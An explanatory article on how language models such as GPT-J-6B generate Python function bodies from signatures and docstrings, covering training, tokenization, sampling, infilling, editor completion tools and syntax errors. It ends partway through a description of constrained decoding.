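# How language models write code from function signatures and docstrings, and why the result can look right and be wrong

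## The task, and how GPT-J-6B learned to do it

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Source code is text, so a model trained on enough of it can write code as well as prose. Programmers commonly use such models to finish a function, a named block of code that takes some inputs and returns a result. The programmer types the first line and a short description of the function's purpose, and the model writes the rest. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that first ran on a version of OpenAI's Codex model, has offered this since 2021. The code usually looks competent but sometimes doesn't do what the description asks, and researchers have put a lot of effort into finding out how often it fails and why.

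In June 2021 the data scientist Max Woolf gave these two lines of Python to GPT-J-6B, an open model that the research group EleutherAI had released that month:

```python
def is_palendrome(s):
    """Check whether a string is a palindrome"""
```

Many of the model's answers consisted of a single line:

```python
    return s == s[::-1]
```

In Python, `s[::-1]` is the string `s` read backwards. The line returns `True` if the string matches its reverse, as "level" does, and `False` if it doesn't, as with "label".

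The first line of the function is its *signature*. It gives the function's name and its inputs, here a single input `s`, and sometimes their types (`s: str` would mark `s` as a string). The sentence between triple quotation marks is the *docstring*, and the indented code below it is the *body*. Names that programmers make up, such as `is_palendrome` and `s`, are *identifiers*. Python attaches no meaning to their spelling, so Woolf's typo doesn't affect the program. Because Woolf left it in, the prompt accidentally tested whether a misspelling would mislead the model. The docstring doesn't affect what the function returns either. Python keeps it as metadata, and other tools can turn it into documentation pages (Miceli Barone and Sennrich, 2017, *A parallel corpus of Python functions and documentation strings*). But for a language model, the docstring is the main evidence of what the body should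 do. The signature and docstring together form the *prompt*, the text that someone gives the model, and the text that the model adds is the *completion*.

Two small changes to the completion show the difference between syntax, the form of code, and semantics, what the code does when it runs. Deleting the last square bracket breaks the grammar of the language, so Python can't run the function. Deleting the minus sign instead leaves the code *syntactically valid*, meaning that it obeys the grammar, and Python runs it. But `s[::1]` is the string read forwards, so the function now compares `s` with itself and returns `True` for every string. A function is *functionally correct* if it returns the intended result for every permitted input, but the intended result can be unclear. "Never odd or even" is a palindrome if spaces and capital letters are ignored, yet the one-line solution counts them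 and returns `False`. The docstring doesn't specify which reading Woolf had in mind.

### What the training rewards

GPT-J-6B processes text as *tokens*, units that may be a whole word, part of a word, a symbol or a run of spaces. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A common word is often one token, while a rare string such as "palendrome" splits into several.

EleutherAI trained the model on a single exercise, which is to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The measure of success is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of *n* tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

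$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the roughly 6 billion numbers that training adjusts, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits per token. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, a token at one in eight has a loss of 3 bits, and a token predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. According to the model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, GPT-J's training processed 402 billion tokens over 383,500 steps, or about a million tokens a step. At each step, the training program computed the loss on a fresh batch of text and adjusted the parameters slightly to lower it.

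The loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to what people wrote, and it falls as that probability rises. Suppose a training file contains the correct palindrome function. A model that expects no minus sign in it would write a useless function, but this error adds to the loss in the same way as failing to guess whether the author would name the input `s` or `text`, and may well add less. If the file has a bug, the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the bug. If the model puts most of its probability on a different body that works equally well, that counts as a poor prediction. The training program never runs the function. The model card includes a similar warning about text in general, that the most likely next token is often not the one that makes the text accurate.

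Matching human text and writing working code are still related, because most code that people publish does roughly what its authors meant. There is also some evidence that language models predict buggy code less well than other code. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), a study of how confident language models are when they complete code, cites a 2016 finding by Ray and colleagues that buggy code has higher entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict. So training on human code should push a model toward correct code to some degree, but only on average and as a side effect.

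### Why ordinary files contain the task

A model can lower its loss on code only as far as code is predictable. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) argued that code is very predictable. Programming languages permit endless variety, they reasoned, but people write the same simple things over and over, and a statistical model can exploit the repetition. Researchers now call this the naturalness hypothesis. In one of their examples, a programmer has typed `for(i=0;i<10`, and anyone who knows C or Java can guess that `;i++){` comes next.

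They tested the idea with n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting what has followed the last few tokens in the training text. They took ten Java projects, removed the comments, trained a model on 90% of each project's lines and measured the cross-entropy on the other 10%, repeating over ten splits. On English prose, the cross-entropy was about 10 bits a token for a model that ignores context, and levelled off a little under 8 bits as the models used more of the preceding words. On Java it settled at 3 to 4 bits, and in some cases under 2. At 3 to 4 bits, a list of 8 to 16 guesses has a good chance of including the right next token. A model that gave every distinct token in one of these projects the same probability would need 13 to 17 bits.

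Hindle and colleagues tested whether their models had learned only Java's grammar, including predictable punctuation such as semicolons and closing brackets. They trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. All ten share Java's grammar, so a model that had learned only grammar should have done as well on the other projects as on its own. The models always did worse on the other projects, because each project has its own vocabulary and its own habits of looping and calling functions, and the models had learned those too. Punctuation may still partly explain why Java is more predictable than English, which this test does not address. The project-specific patterns were strong enough to be useful. In a simulation on held-back files, the researchers merged the model's suggestions into those of Eclipse, a popular code editor. The merged list of ten suggestions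 saved 27% more keystrokes than Eclipse's own list, and a list of two saved 61% more. About half of the model's successful suggestions were names from the project rather than Java keywords.

The regularity is stronger in code that language models write. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) applied the n-gram method to Python, Java and C code by human programmers and three language models. With differences in identifiers evened out, the human code had the highest cross-entropy in all three languages. Models that learn from human code seem to reproduce its common patterns more faithfully than its variety. The reverse test supports this. An n-gram model trained on the language models' Python had a perplexity of 88 to 89 on human Python, which means it was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

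Repetition explains how a model can learn to write plausible Python. To learn to write a function's body from its description, the model also needs many examples of the two together, and GitHub, the largest host of public code, has many. Miceli Barone and Sennrich collected functions from public repositories there and split each into its declaration (the signature), docstring and body. They obtained 150,370 functions with all three parts and another 161,630 without a docstring, so nearly half had a description. The median docstring was 16 tokens long, and the median body was 40. *CodeExp* (2022), a later dataset, contains 2,285,387 pairs of Python functions and docstrings from about 55,000 well-regarded repositories.

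A Python programmer writes these parts in a fixed order, with the docstring after the signature and before the body. That order turns the task into ordinary next-token prediction. The probability of a whole body of *m* tokens, b₁ to bₘ, given the prompt, is a product:

$$p(\text{body} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(b_j \mid \text{prompt}, b_1,\dots,b_{j-1})$$

Each factor is the same kind of prediction that the training loss scores whenever a documented function appears in the training text. The model doesn't have to be told that the docstring is an instruction, because a prompt like Woolf's resembles the start of a familiar kind of file, and the most likely continuation is code that does what the docstring describes.

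Earlier researchers treated the task as translation, which was harder. Hindle and colleagues proposed learning from code and English that appear side by side, such as comments and the lines near them, and searching for the code most likely to match an English description. Miceli Barone and Sennrich trained a neural translation system on their own corpus. It scored 10 to 11 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference, while good translation between human languages reaches about 40. In early 2021, in *Automatic Code Generation using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Perez, Ottens and Viswanathan stated the task in the form still used today, with the signature and docstring as input and the function body as output. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 117 million parameters, and continued its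 training on Python functions from GitHub. In one of their published samples, the docstring is about building the transition matrix for a statistical trend model, but the output looks like Python that somebody might have written for another purpose. It strings together reasonable-looking assignments, if-statements and method calls, repeats the comment "Create the columns" several times, and sets the title and axis labels of a chart.

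### GPT-J-6B and its training text

GPT-J-6B learned from the same next-token exercise but has about fifty times as many parameters. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. According to its model card, it has 28 layers, each of which represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains 16 attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feedforward block, which processes each position on its own. In the palindrome example, an attention head can carry the name `s` from the signature down to the `return` line. The model can take in 2,048 tokens at once, which is far more than a short prompt needs but far less than most software projects contain.

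Komatsuzaki, who proposed the project and announced the release, wrote that the design closely followed the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The changes were minor, such as running the two parts of each layer in parallel to reduce communication between chips. Ben Wang wrote the code. InfoQ (2021) reported that training took about five weeks on Google's specialised TPU chips.

GPT-J also uses the same tokens as GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that this vocabulary is inefficient for code, mainly because it uses too many tokens for the spaces that indent a program. Adding tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

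The larger difference from GPT-3 was in what the model read. EleutherAI used the Pile, a public collection of 825 GiB of text that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, assembled from 22 sources. They included GitHub because GPT-3 had managed to write plausible code without any dedicated code in its training data, and they expected a model with such data to do better. The other relevant source is Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose best-known member is Stack Overflow, for programmers. The network also covers gardening and Buddhism, so its share of the Pile overstates the amount of programming advice. GPT-3's mixture, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes it, was mostly web pages:

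| Source of text | GPT-J-6B (the Pile) | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 28% | 82% |
| Books | 15% | 16% |
| Wikipedia | 1.5% | 3% |
| GitHub code | 7.6% | no separate set |
| Stack Exchange | 5.1% | no separate set |
| Other (research papers, court opinions, patents, chat logs and more) | 43% | none |

The GPT-3 column adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. The percentages for the Pile are shares of bytes, after Gao and colleagues gave extra weight to the sources they thought best. Based on their figures, the weighted Pile has about 395 billion tokens, so GPT-J's 402 billion training tokens amount to roughly one pass through it. Code splits into more tokens per byte than prose does, so GitHub's 7.6% share of the bytes means at least 30 billion tokens.

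### Woolf's comparison with GPT-3

Woolf tested GPT-3 in 2020 and gave GPT-J the same prompts in 2021. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as GPT-J, did better on most of them, but on code GPT-J did very well and GPT-3 did very poorly. Woolf attributed this to training data, since the Pile, which GPT-J was trained on, gives much weight to GitHub and Stack Overflow, while GPT-3 learned mostly from a crawl of the general web.

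Woolf then wrote new prompts for GPT-J, nearly all of them a Python signature with a one-line docstring. For `is_even(i)`, the model almost always gave a correct body. When the docstring asked for a version that runs in factorial time, an extremely slow way to check whether a number is even, the quality dropped sharply. None of the published completions took factorial time, and one tested for prime numbers instead, returning `False` for any number with a divisor between 1 and itself. Other prompts were jokes, such as `is_bird(img)`, `is_sarcasm(s)` and a function to decide whether a person "should be terminated", and a few gave the opening of a class, a bundle of data and functions, to represent a car or a person.

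This evidence is an informed user's impression. Woolf chose the published examples by hand and cut them short, ran no tests on them and reported no success rate. A year earlier, Woolf had warned readers that showing only the best GPT-3 outputs suggests that all its outputs are as good. Woolf did put the raw outputs in a public repository, so anyone can check how much better the selection makes the model look.

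The observation has held up under better tests. Chen and colleagues cited it and ran GPT-J on 164 programming problems with automatic checks. GPT-J solved about 11% on the first attempt, while GPT-3 models of every size solved almost none. Yet on ordinary language tasks, GPT-J was nearly level with the GPT-3 model of about the same size, which has 6.7 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model card reports 69.7% for GPT-J and 70.3% for the GPT-3 model. Since the two models also have similar designs, the likeliest cause of their difference on code is the training text.

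Gao and colleagues had already tested that cause in something close to a controlled experiment. They trained three models with the same architecture and 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text: one on the Pile, one on a raw crawl of the web, and one on CC-100, a heavily filtered crawl. On held-out GitHub files, the loss in bits per byte was 0.56 for the Pile model, 0.93 for the raw-crawl model and 1.65 for the CC-100 model. On ordinary web pages the three were almost equal, at 1.00, 1.03 and 1.09. In a separate measurement, the largest GPT-3 model also had a loss of 0.56 on GitHub text, so a little code in the training data improved prediction as much as a hundredfold increase in size. Some of the Pile model's advantage may come from duplicated files, because programmers often copy code and Gao and colleagues could not rule out that the same documents appeared in both the training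 and test data. The result also covers only prediction. GPT-3 predicted GitHub text as well as the small Pile model did, but solved almost none of the problems that Chen and colleagues set.

Komatsuzaki's announcement includes an example of plausible but incorrect code from GPT-J. The prompt was the start of a class for multi-headed attention, the mechanism GPT-J uses. The completion used the right software library, stored the settings in the usual way and began a second function with a neat docstring about masks and token sequences, but the layers it set up would not compute attention. Komatsuzaki commented that the model had an idea of what attention is like but not of its precise mechanism.

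GPT-J-6B is a historical model now. Within a month of its release, Chen and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter version of Codex, a twentieth of GPT-J's size, that did slightly better on the same problems. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) tests open models of about GPT-J's size on programming contest problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether small models can take on real programming jobs.

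## How a completion is produced, token by token

GPT-J-6B predicts one token at a time. A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text. The model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Completing the palindrome prompt with `return s == s[::-1]` takes about a dozen rounds.

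### Splitting code into tokens

GPT-J shares GPT-2's vocabulary, which OpenAI built by byte-pair encoding, a method that gives common chunks of text their own tokens by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring tokens. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) demonstrates it on the string `aaabdaaabac`. The most common pair is `aa`, so the algorithm creates a new token, Z, and rewrites the string as `ZabdZabac`. It then replaces `ab` with Y and `ZY` with X, which leaves `XdXac`, or 5 tokens instead of 11. For GPT-2, OpenAI started with the 256 possible values of a byte and made 50,000 such merges.

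The merges favour whatever is common in the text the algorithm is run on, which for GPT-2 was text from the web. English words rarely have more than one space before them, and GPT-2 has tokens for many words with that space attached, such as " the". Python code has many longer runs of spaces, because indentation marks which lines belong to a function or a loop. According to *LLM Tokenization*, a set of notes on Karpathy's lecture, GPT-2's tokenizer makes each space of indentation a separate token. A line inside a loop inside a function usually starts with eight spaces, so its indentation can take more tokens than its code. Those tokens count towards GPT-J's 2,048-token limit, and when the model writes the line itself, nearly every space takes another round of the generation loop.

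Chen and colleagues reduced Codex's total token count by about 30% by adding whitespace tokens, each of which can cover a whole indent. Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *InCoder*, also let tokens extend across the spaces between words, so that a common phrase such as `import numpy as np` became a single token. Their training text, about three-quarters code and the rest from Stack Overflow, needed 45% fewer tokens than with GPT-2's tokenizer. Formatting still used tokens in later models. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) measured how many input tokens are saved by removing it from code. Newlines accounted for 14.6% of the tokens for Claude 3.7, 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 and 7.5% for GPT-4o, and indentation for another 8% to 10% in each.

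Karpathy and Turgutlu also attribute models' trouble with reversing strings to tokens, since a token hides the letters inside it. The palindrome function avoids that difficulty because the model only has to write `s[::-1]`, and Python reverses the string when the function runs.

### From tokens to probabilities

The tokenizer passes the model a list of token numbers. For each one, GPT-J looks up a row of 4,096 numbers in a table learned in training, and these rows pass through its layers. According to Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-J 6B*, each attention head works with 256 numbers per token, and the feedforward block expands each row to 16,384 numbers and then compresses it again. To keep track of order, GPT-J rotates 64 of each head's 256 numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. This lets the strength of a head's connection between two tokens depend on the distance between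 them, which helps the model distinguish `a - b` from `b - a`.

Information flows only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, then

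$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1, these are the probabilities used to compute the training loss. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens and a higher one spreads it more evenly, but the ranking stays the same. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the likeliest token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

An illustration with invented probabilities shows how much the temperature matters. Suppose the model has written `return s == s[::` and only three tokens could follow. (A real tokenizer might divide these characters differently.)

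| Next token | Resulting code | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.2 | *T* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-` | `s[::-1]`, the string backwards | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| `1` | `s[::1]`, the string forwards | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| `]` | `s[::]`, the string forwards | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |

Only the minus sign leads to a working function, since the other two versions compare the string with itself.

Chen and colleagues also trimmed the list before drawing from it. They used *nucleus sampling*, or top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had introduced. The nucleus V⁽ᵖ⁾ is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold *p*:

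$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x) \ge p$$

The software discards every token outside the nucleus and divides the probabilities of the rest by their total, *p′*, so that they add up to 1 again:

$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/p' & \text{if } x \in V^{(p)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.95. The software normally applies the temperature before the cut-off. At a temperature of 0.2, the minus sign's probability alone exceeds 0.95, so the software is certain to choose it. At 0.8, the minus sign and the digit together reach only 0.93, so the software keeps the bracket too and chooses among all three.

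Holtzman and colleagues designed the cut-off to exclude what they called the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary that are poor choices at any given point. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to make a text incoherent. When GPT-2 continued a story by drawing from the full list, it drifted into nonsense. When the researchers searched for the most probable continuation instead, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. The comment that kept reappearing in the GPT-2 code sample by Perez, Ottens and Viswanathan may be an example of the same loop.

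These experiments used prose, where many continuations are acceptable. Fewer are acceptable in code, and a probability cut-off can't separate plausible bugs from correct tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability, meaning it could occur in the kind of text the model is imitating. People write bugs, so buggy tokens can meet that condition. Some tools also remove tokens that would break the programming language's grammar, but this wouldn't help in the palindrome example, because all three versions are valid Python.

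### Why more attempts call for a higher temperature

The best temperature depends on how many completions the user can try. Chen and colleagues found that for a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, 0.2 worked best for a single attempt at each problem and 0.8 for a hundred. They scored the hundred attempts with pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if any sample passes the tests. Extra wrong answers don't lower this score, and a more varied set of samples is more likely to include a right one.

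The invented probabilities can show the switch. Imagine two problems, each of which turns on a single token. In the easy one, the right token has a probability of 0.6, as above. In the hard one, a wrong token has 0.6 and the right one has 0.3. With the 0.95 cut-off, the chances of solving them are:

| Attempts | Temperature | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
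| 1 | 0.8 | 65% | 28% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.8 | over 99.9% | 96% | 98% |

At a low temperature, the model gives the same answer every time, so nine more attempts are wasted.

Real problems behave much like this. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four open models on code, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every problem, either the greedy answer was right and the success rate fell as the temperature rose, or the greedy answer was wrong and the success rate rose to a single peak before falling. Because the peak lies at different temperatures for different problems, a mixture of temperatures can do better than any single one. The best mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts,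 but choosing a single temperature to suit the number of attempts recovered much of that gain.

Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. *S* (2025), a study of repeated sampling for code, found that results improved up to about 0.7 and then levelled off or got worse. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found that the best setting also depends on the model's training. With 128 samples, they suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained further on the task. A specialised model puts more of its probability on sensible tokens, so it can tolerate more randomness.

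This assumes some way to recognise the right answer among the samples. A programmer working in an editor usually has no tests ready and wants to read only one completion. The single-attempt result matters more there, unless the tool can rank several samples by another signal, such as the model's own probabilities.

### Repeating, and knowing when to stop

Each token the software picks is added to the text, and the model reads it along with the prompt when producing the next token. A model that writes from left to right cannot go back and delete a token, as a programmer would on noticing a mistake. One of GPT-J's published answers to the palindrome prompt begins by returning `False` if the string's length is odd. This wrongly rejects "level", and no later line could have repaired the function because it returns before reaching them.

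Even a small risk at each step adds up. If every token in a 40-token body had a 99% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, the whole body would be right only about 67% of the time. The independence assumption is probably too generous. Du and colleagues measured a language model's uncertainty about each next token as they raised the temperature, and found that it rose gently and then jumped. When they repeated the measurement at the same temperatures on text the model had produced greedily, there was no jump. The jump therefore came mostly from the sampled text rather than directly from the flattening of the probabilities. They explain it with a model in which one bad token makes further bad tokens more likely, though the language model sometimes recovers.

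The loop also needs a way to stop. Python files usually contain many functions, so a model trained on them tends to follow a finished function with another one, or with code that calls it. Chen and colleagues therefore used *stop sequences*, strings that make the software halt as soon as they appear in the output. They used `\nclass`, `\ndef`, `\n#`, `\nif` and `\nprint`, where `\n` stands for a new line. Each matches a line that starts at the left margin, which usually means the function is over, because a function's body is indented.

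The rule is crude. If the model writes a body that calls a helper function and then starts to define the helper below it, `\ndef` cuts off the definition and the completion fails. An unindented line that starts with `import`, for instance, doesn't trigger any of the five stop sequences.

### Using the code after the gap

Programmers often want code inserted in the middle of a file, where the lines below the gap contain useful information. For example, a return statement there may refer to a variable that the missing lines have to create. A left-to-right model like GPT-J can't use the lines below the gap because it conditions only on what comes before.

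Fried and colleagues trained a model to fill gaps in code by rearranging its training text. They cut one or more random stretches of code from each file, left a numbered marker in each gap, and moved the missing code to the end of the file, between a copy of its marker and an end marker. The model still learned to predict each token from the ones before it, but when it reached the missing code, those tokens included the code that originally followed the gap. To fill a gap, a user puts a marker there, repeats the marker after the rest of the file, and lets the model continue until it produces the end marker.

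They tested the method on HumanEval, the set of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues had written. They blanked out each line of the reference solutions in turn and ran the completed function against its tests. Using the same 6.7-billion-parameter model for every method, they got these pass rates:

| Method | One missing line | One or more missing lines |
|---|---|---|
| Write from the code before the gap | 48.2% | 24.9% |
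| Write ten versions that way, keep the one that makes the whole function most probable | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| Infill, using the code on both sides | 69.0% | 38.6% |

Infilling helped more when more of the function lay below the gap. Filling a gap is easier than writing a whole function because everything around the gap is already correct.

In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022), Bavarian, Jun and colleagues at OpenAI split half of their training documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, and put the middle last. They trained eight sizes of model, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the rearranged documents. At every size, both versions were about equally good at ordinary left-to-right prediction, but only the ones trained on rearranged documents learned to fill gaps well. Teaching an existing model to fill gaps took a lot of extra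 computation.

In their method, the model produces an end-of-text token to mark that it has joined the two sides. If that token doesn't arrive within a reasonable length, the model is often having difficulty connecting them, and the code is usually worse. They also found that many changes to the training recipe hardly affected the loss but greatly changed how often the sampled code passed its tests.

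### What completion tools do now

Infilling is still the basis of inline completion, the grey text that an editor offers at the cursor. *From Completion to Editing* (2026) lists GitHub Copilot among the tools that use it, and *Green AI* (2026) describes it as a better match for interactive editing than left-to-right completion. General chat models are worse at infilling. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) reports that they insert code in the wrong place, repeat what comes before the cursor and overwrite what comes after it. GitHub therefore trained a separate model for Copilot's completions. GitHub also tests for mistakes that arise when the programmer pauses partway through a word, such as completing a name as `dataet` instead of `dataset`. Bavarian and colleagues had cut their documents before splitting them into tokens, so the gaps they trained on could start in the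 middle of a word.

Several editors now also predict changes to existing code. GitHub launched "next edit suggestions" for Copilot in February 2025. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review, but the result was overcautious and worse than an ordinary language model without that training. Pull requests don't show the order in which someone made the edits, or when it was best to suggest nothing. GitHub got better results from recordings of volunteers editing code.

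Early next edit suggestions worked only near the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes adding a second model that predicts where in the file the next change belongs, after which the original model writes it. In a live comparison, programmers wrote 23% more code through the feature, though they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Further training that penalized unnecessary jumps reduced the rejections. *A new Tab model* (Kravtsov) describes a similar feature in the editor Cursor, and *Next Edit Prediction* describes one in Android Studio, Google's editor. Next edit suggestions haven't replaced inline completion. During an outage on June 17, 2026, edit suggestions failed for about two hours while ordinary completions kept working (GitHub, *Disruption with Copilot next edit suggestions*, 2026).

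A model can't take back an early token, but it can fix a resulting mistake by rewriting the code. The editor company Zed (2025) built a model, Zeta, that writes a new version of the code around the cursor, so it can remove a mistake already in the file. Each token of the new version is still final once the software has picked it, and rewriting takes many more tokens than filling a gap. Zed made up some of the time with *speculative decoding*, in which the software proposes several tokens at once from the old code and the model checks them in parallel. This helps because most of the region stays the same. In the May 2026 version, the model outputs only the part around the change. According to Zed, that cut the average output from about 270 tokens to 90 and the median response time from 189 to 136 milliseconds.

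New models are still trained on infilling, sometimes in the form of an edit. Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained both to fill gaps and to write search-and-replace patches, which give a piece of existing code and its replacement. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that the patches worked better than gap-filling in a chat format, probably because they resemble the pull requests in the model's earlier training data.

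A few tools don't generate code from left to right. Zed's *Choose Your Edit Prediction Provider* (2026) lists Mercury Coder, a diffusion model, among the models programmers can select. Mercury Coder refines the whole output in parallel over several passes, so a token near the start can still change after the model has drafted the end.

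## Why the output usually parses

Most of the code that language models write *parses*, meaning that it follows Python's grammar, even though nothing in the generation loop checks this. Code that parses may still not *run*, meaning finish without crashing, and code that runs may still not be correct.

GPT-J's published completions include code that doesn't parse, code that loads but crashes when run, and code that runs but returns the wrong answer. One answer to the `is_bird(img)` prompt opens a parenthesis and never closes it. One palindrome function calls `xrange`, which Python 3 doesn't have. Another compares only the first and last characters, so it returns `True` for "label".

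### Why grammar is the easiest level to learn

A language model's training data contains far more examples of Python's grammar than of any particular task. A file with twenty functions has twenty examples of the colon that ends a signature and the indented block that follows it, and every other Python file follows the same rules. Code that reverses a string appears far less often, and the formula for one shop's discounts may appear only once. The examples of grammar also contain unusually few errors, because a programmer notices a missing bracket the first time the file runs, whereas a wrong result can go unnoticed for years.

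A model can apply most grammar rules using nearby text. The colon comes right after the signature's closing parenthesis, and each line's indentation depends largely on the line above. Closing brackets are harder because the opening one may be many tokens back, but in a short function it is rarely more than a few lines away. Language designers also keep these rules simple. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) points out that a programming language needs a grammar that people can learn and compilers can process efficiently, while human languages are ambiguous and their speakers don't always follow the rules. A stricter grammar leaves the model fewer choices at each step.

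If models learn grammar through repetition, even a strong model should struggle with a language it has hardly seen. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* using Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. They gave six large models 248 tasks and ran the resulting code through Cangjie's compiler, which translates code into runnable form and rejects any that breaks the language's rules. GPT-5's code compiled on about 5% of the tasks. Across the six models, 84% of the failed attempts used another language's syntax, such as Python's `for i in range(n)`.

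Adding a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's grammar to the prompt raised GPT-5's rate to 58%. Also adding a correct Python solution to translate lowered the rate to 40%, because the model reverted to Python syntax. With the summary in the prompt, the most common failure across the models became calling functions that Cangjie lacks or calling real ones incorrectly.

### Where GPT-J breaks the grammar

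At least three of GPT-J's roughly 60 published completions don't parse. The examples were hand-picked, so they show what kind of syntax errors the model makes but not how often it makes them.

The `is_bird` answer with the unclosed parenthesis checks whether the image is one particular file on somebody's computer. The missing parenthesis may have been in a part cut from the published excerpt. The other two mistakes are clearly the model's. An answer to `is_cake(cake)`, whose docstring asks "whether the cake is true", contains this line:

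```python
        print('Yes, it's a true cake')
```

The apostrophe in "it's" is the same character that opened the string, so the string ends after `Yes, it` and the stray `s` causes a syntax error. An apostrophe and an *s* often follow "it" in English, and they are wrong here only because of a quotation mark several tokens earlier. Another answer to the same prompt avoids the error by putting "It's a lie!" in double quotation marks.

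The third mistake is in a class representing an artificial intelligence. After `self.random = RandomAI(self)`, the model wrote `self.global = GlobalAI(self)`. Almost any other word would have worked in this pattern, but `global` is a reserved word in Python and can't be used this way to name an attribute (a piece of data attached to an object).

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) covers GPT-Neo, a closely related 2.7-billion-parameter model also trained on the Pile. After further training on programming problems, GPT-Neo made syntax errors in about 3% of its solutions to the easiest problems. The figure was about 59% for GPT-3, which had no such training and saw only two worked examples in its prompt. But GPT-Neo solved just 3.9% of those problems, so nearly all of its wrong programs parsed. One program in the paper, by a version of GPT-2, prepares tables of factorials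 modulo a large prime, as an expert might for a counting problem, but then applies the wrong formula and fails every test.

### Python 2 in a Python 3 world

Python 3 appeared in 2008 and deliberately broke some older code. Programmers kept writing Python 2 for years afterwards, and much of their code was still on GitHub when EleutherAI compiled the Pile. That code is the most likely source of several Python 2 names in GPT-J's completions, including `xrange`, which Python 3 replaced with `range`; `raw_input`, now called `input`; and `sys.maxint`, which no longer exists.

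All of these parse in Python 3. The grammar treats `xrange(10)` as a name followed by something in parentheses, and Python looks up the name only when it runs that line. The palindrome function that uses `xrange` therefore loads without an error and crashes the first time someone calls it.

Code that relies on Python 2's division can fail more subtly. One palindrome function loops over `range(1, l/2)`, where `l` is the length of the string. Dividing 4 by 2 gave the integer 2 in Python 2, but it gives 2.0 in Python 3, which `range` doesn't accept. Every name exists and every bracket matches, but the value has the wrong type. This function never reaches that error. An earlier line tries to read the character one place before the start of the string, which crashes the function on every string of even length from four characters up.

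Other completions use features that only Python 3 has, such as f-strings, which insert values directly into text. A two-line prompt, unlike most longer files, contains no clue to the version, so the model mixes the conventions of Python 2 and Python 3.

### Making syntax errors impossible

Software can rule out syntax errors while a model is writing. The technique, called *constrained decoding*, changes only how the software picks each token. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *SynCode*, built a version that covers most of the commonly used grammar of Python and Go. It works in four steps:

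1. A parser reads the code so far and keeps a *parser state*. This records which kinds of symbol may come next and any unfinished fragment at the end, such as `ret`, which could become `return` or a longer name.
2. From this state, the software builds a *mask*, with a 1 for each token in the vocabulary that could continue a valid program and a 0 for each token that couldn't. A model's tokens don't line up with a language's symbols, so SynCode works out in advance which tokens fit which situations.
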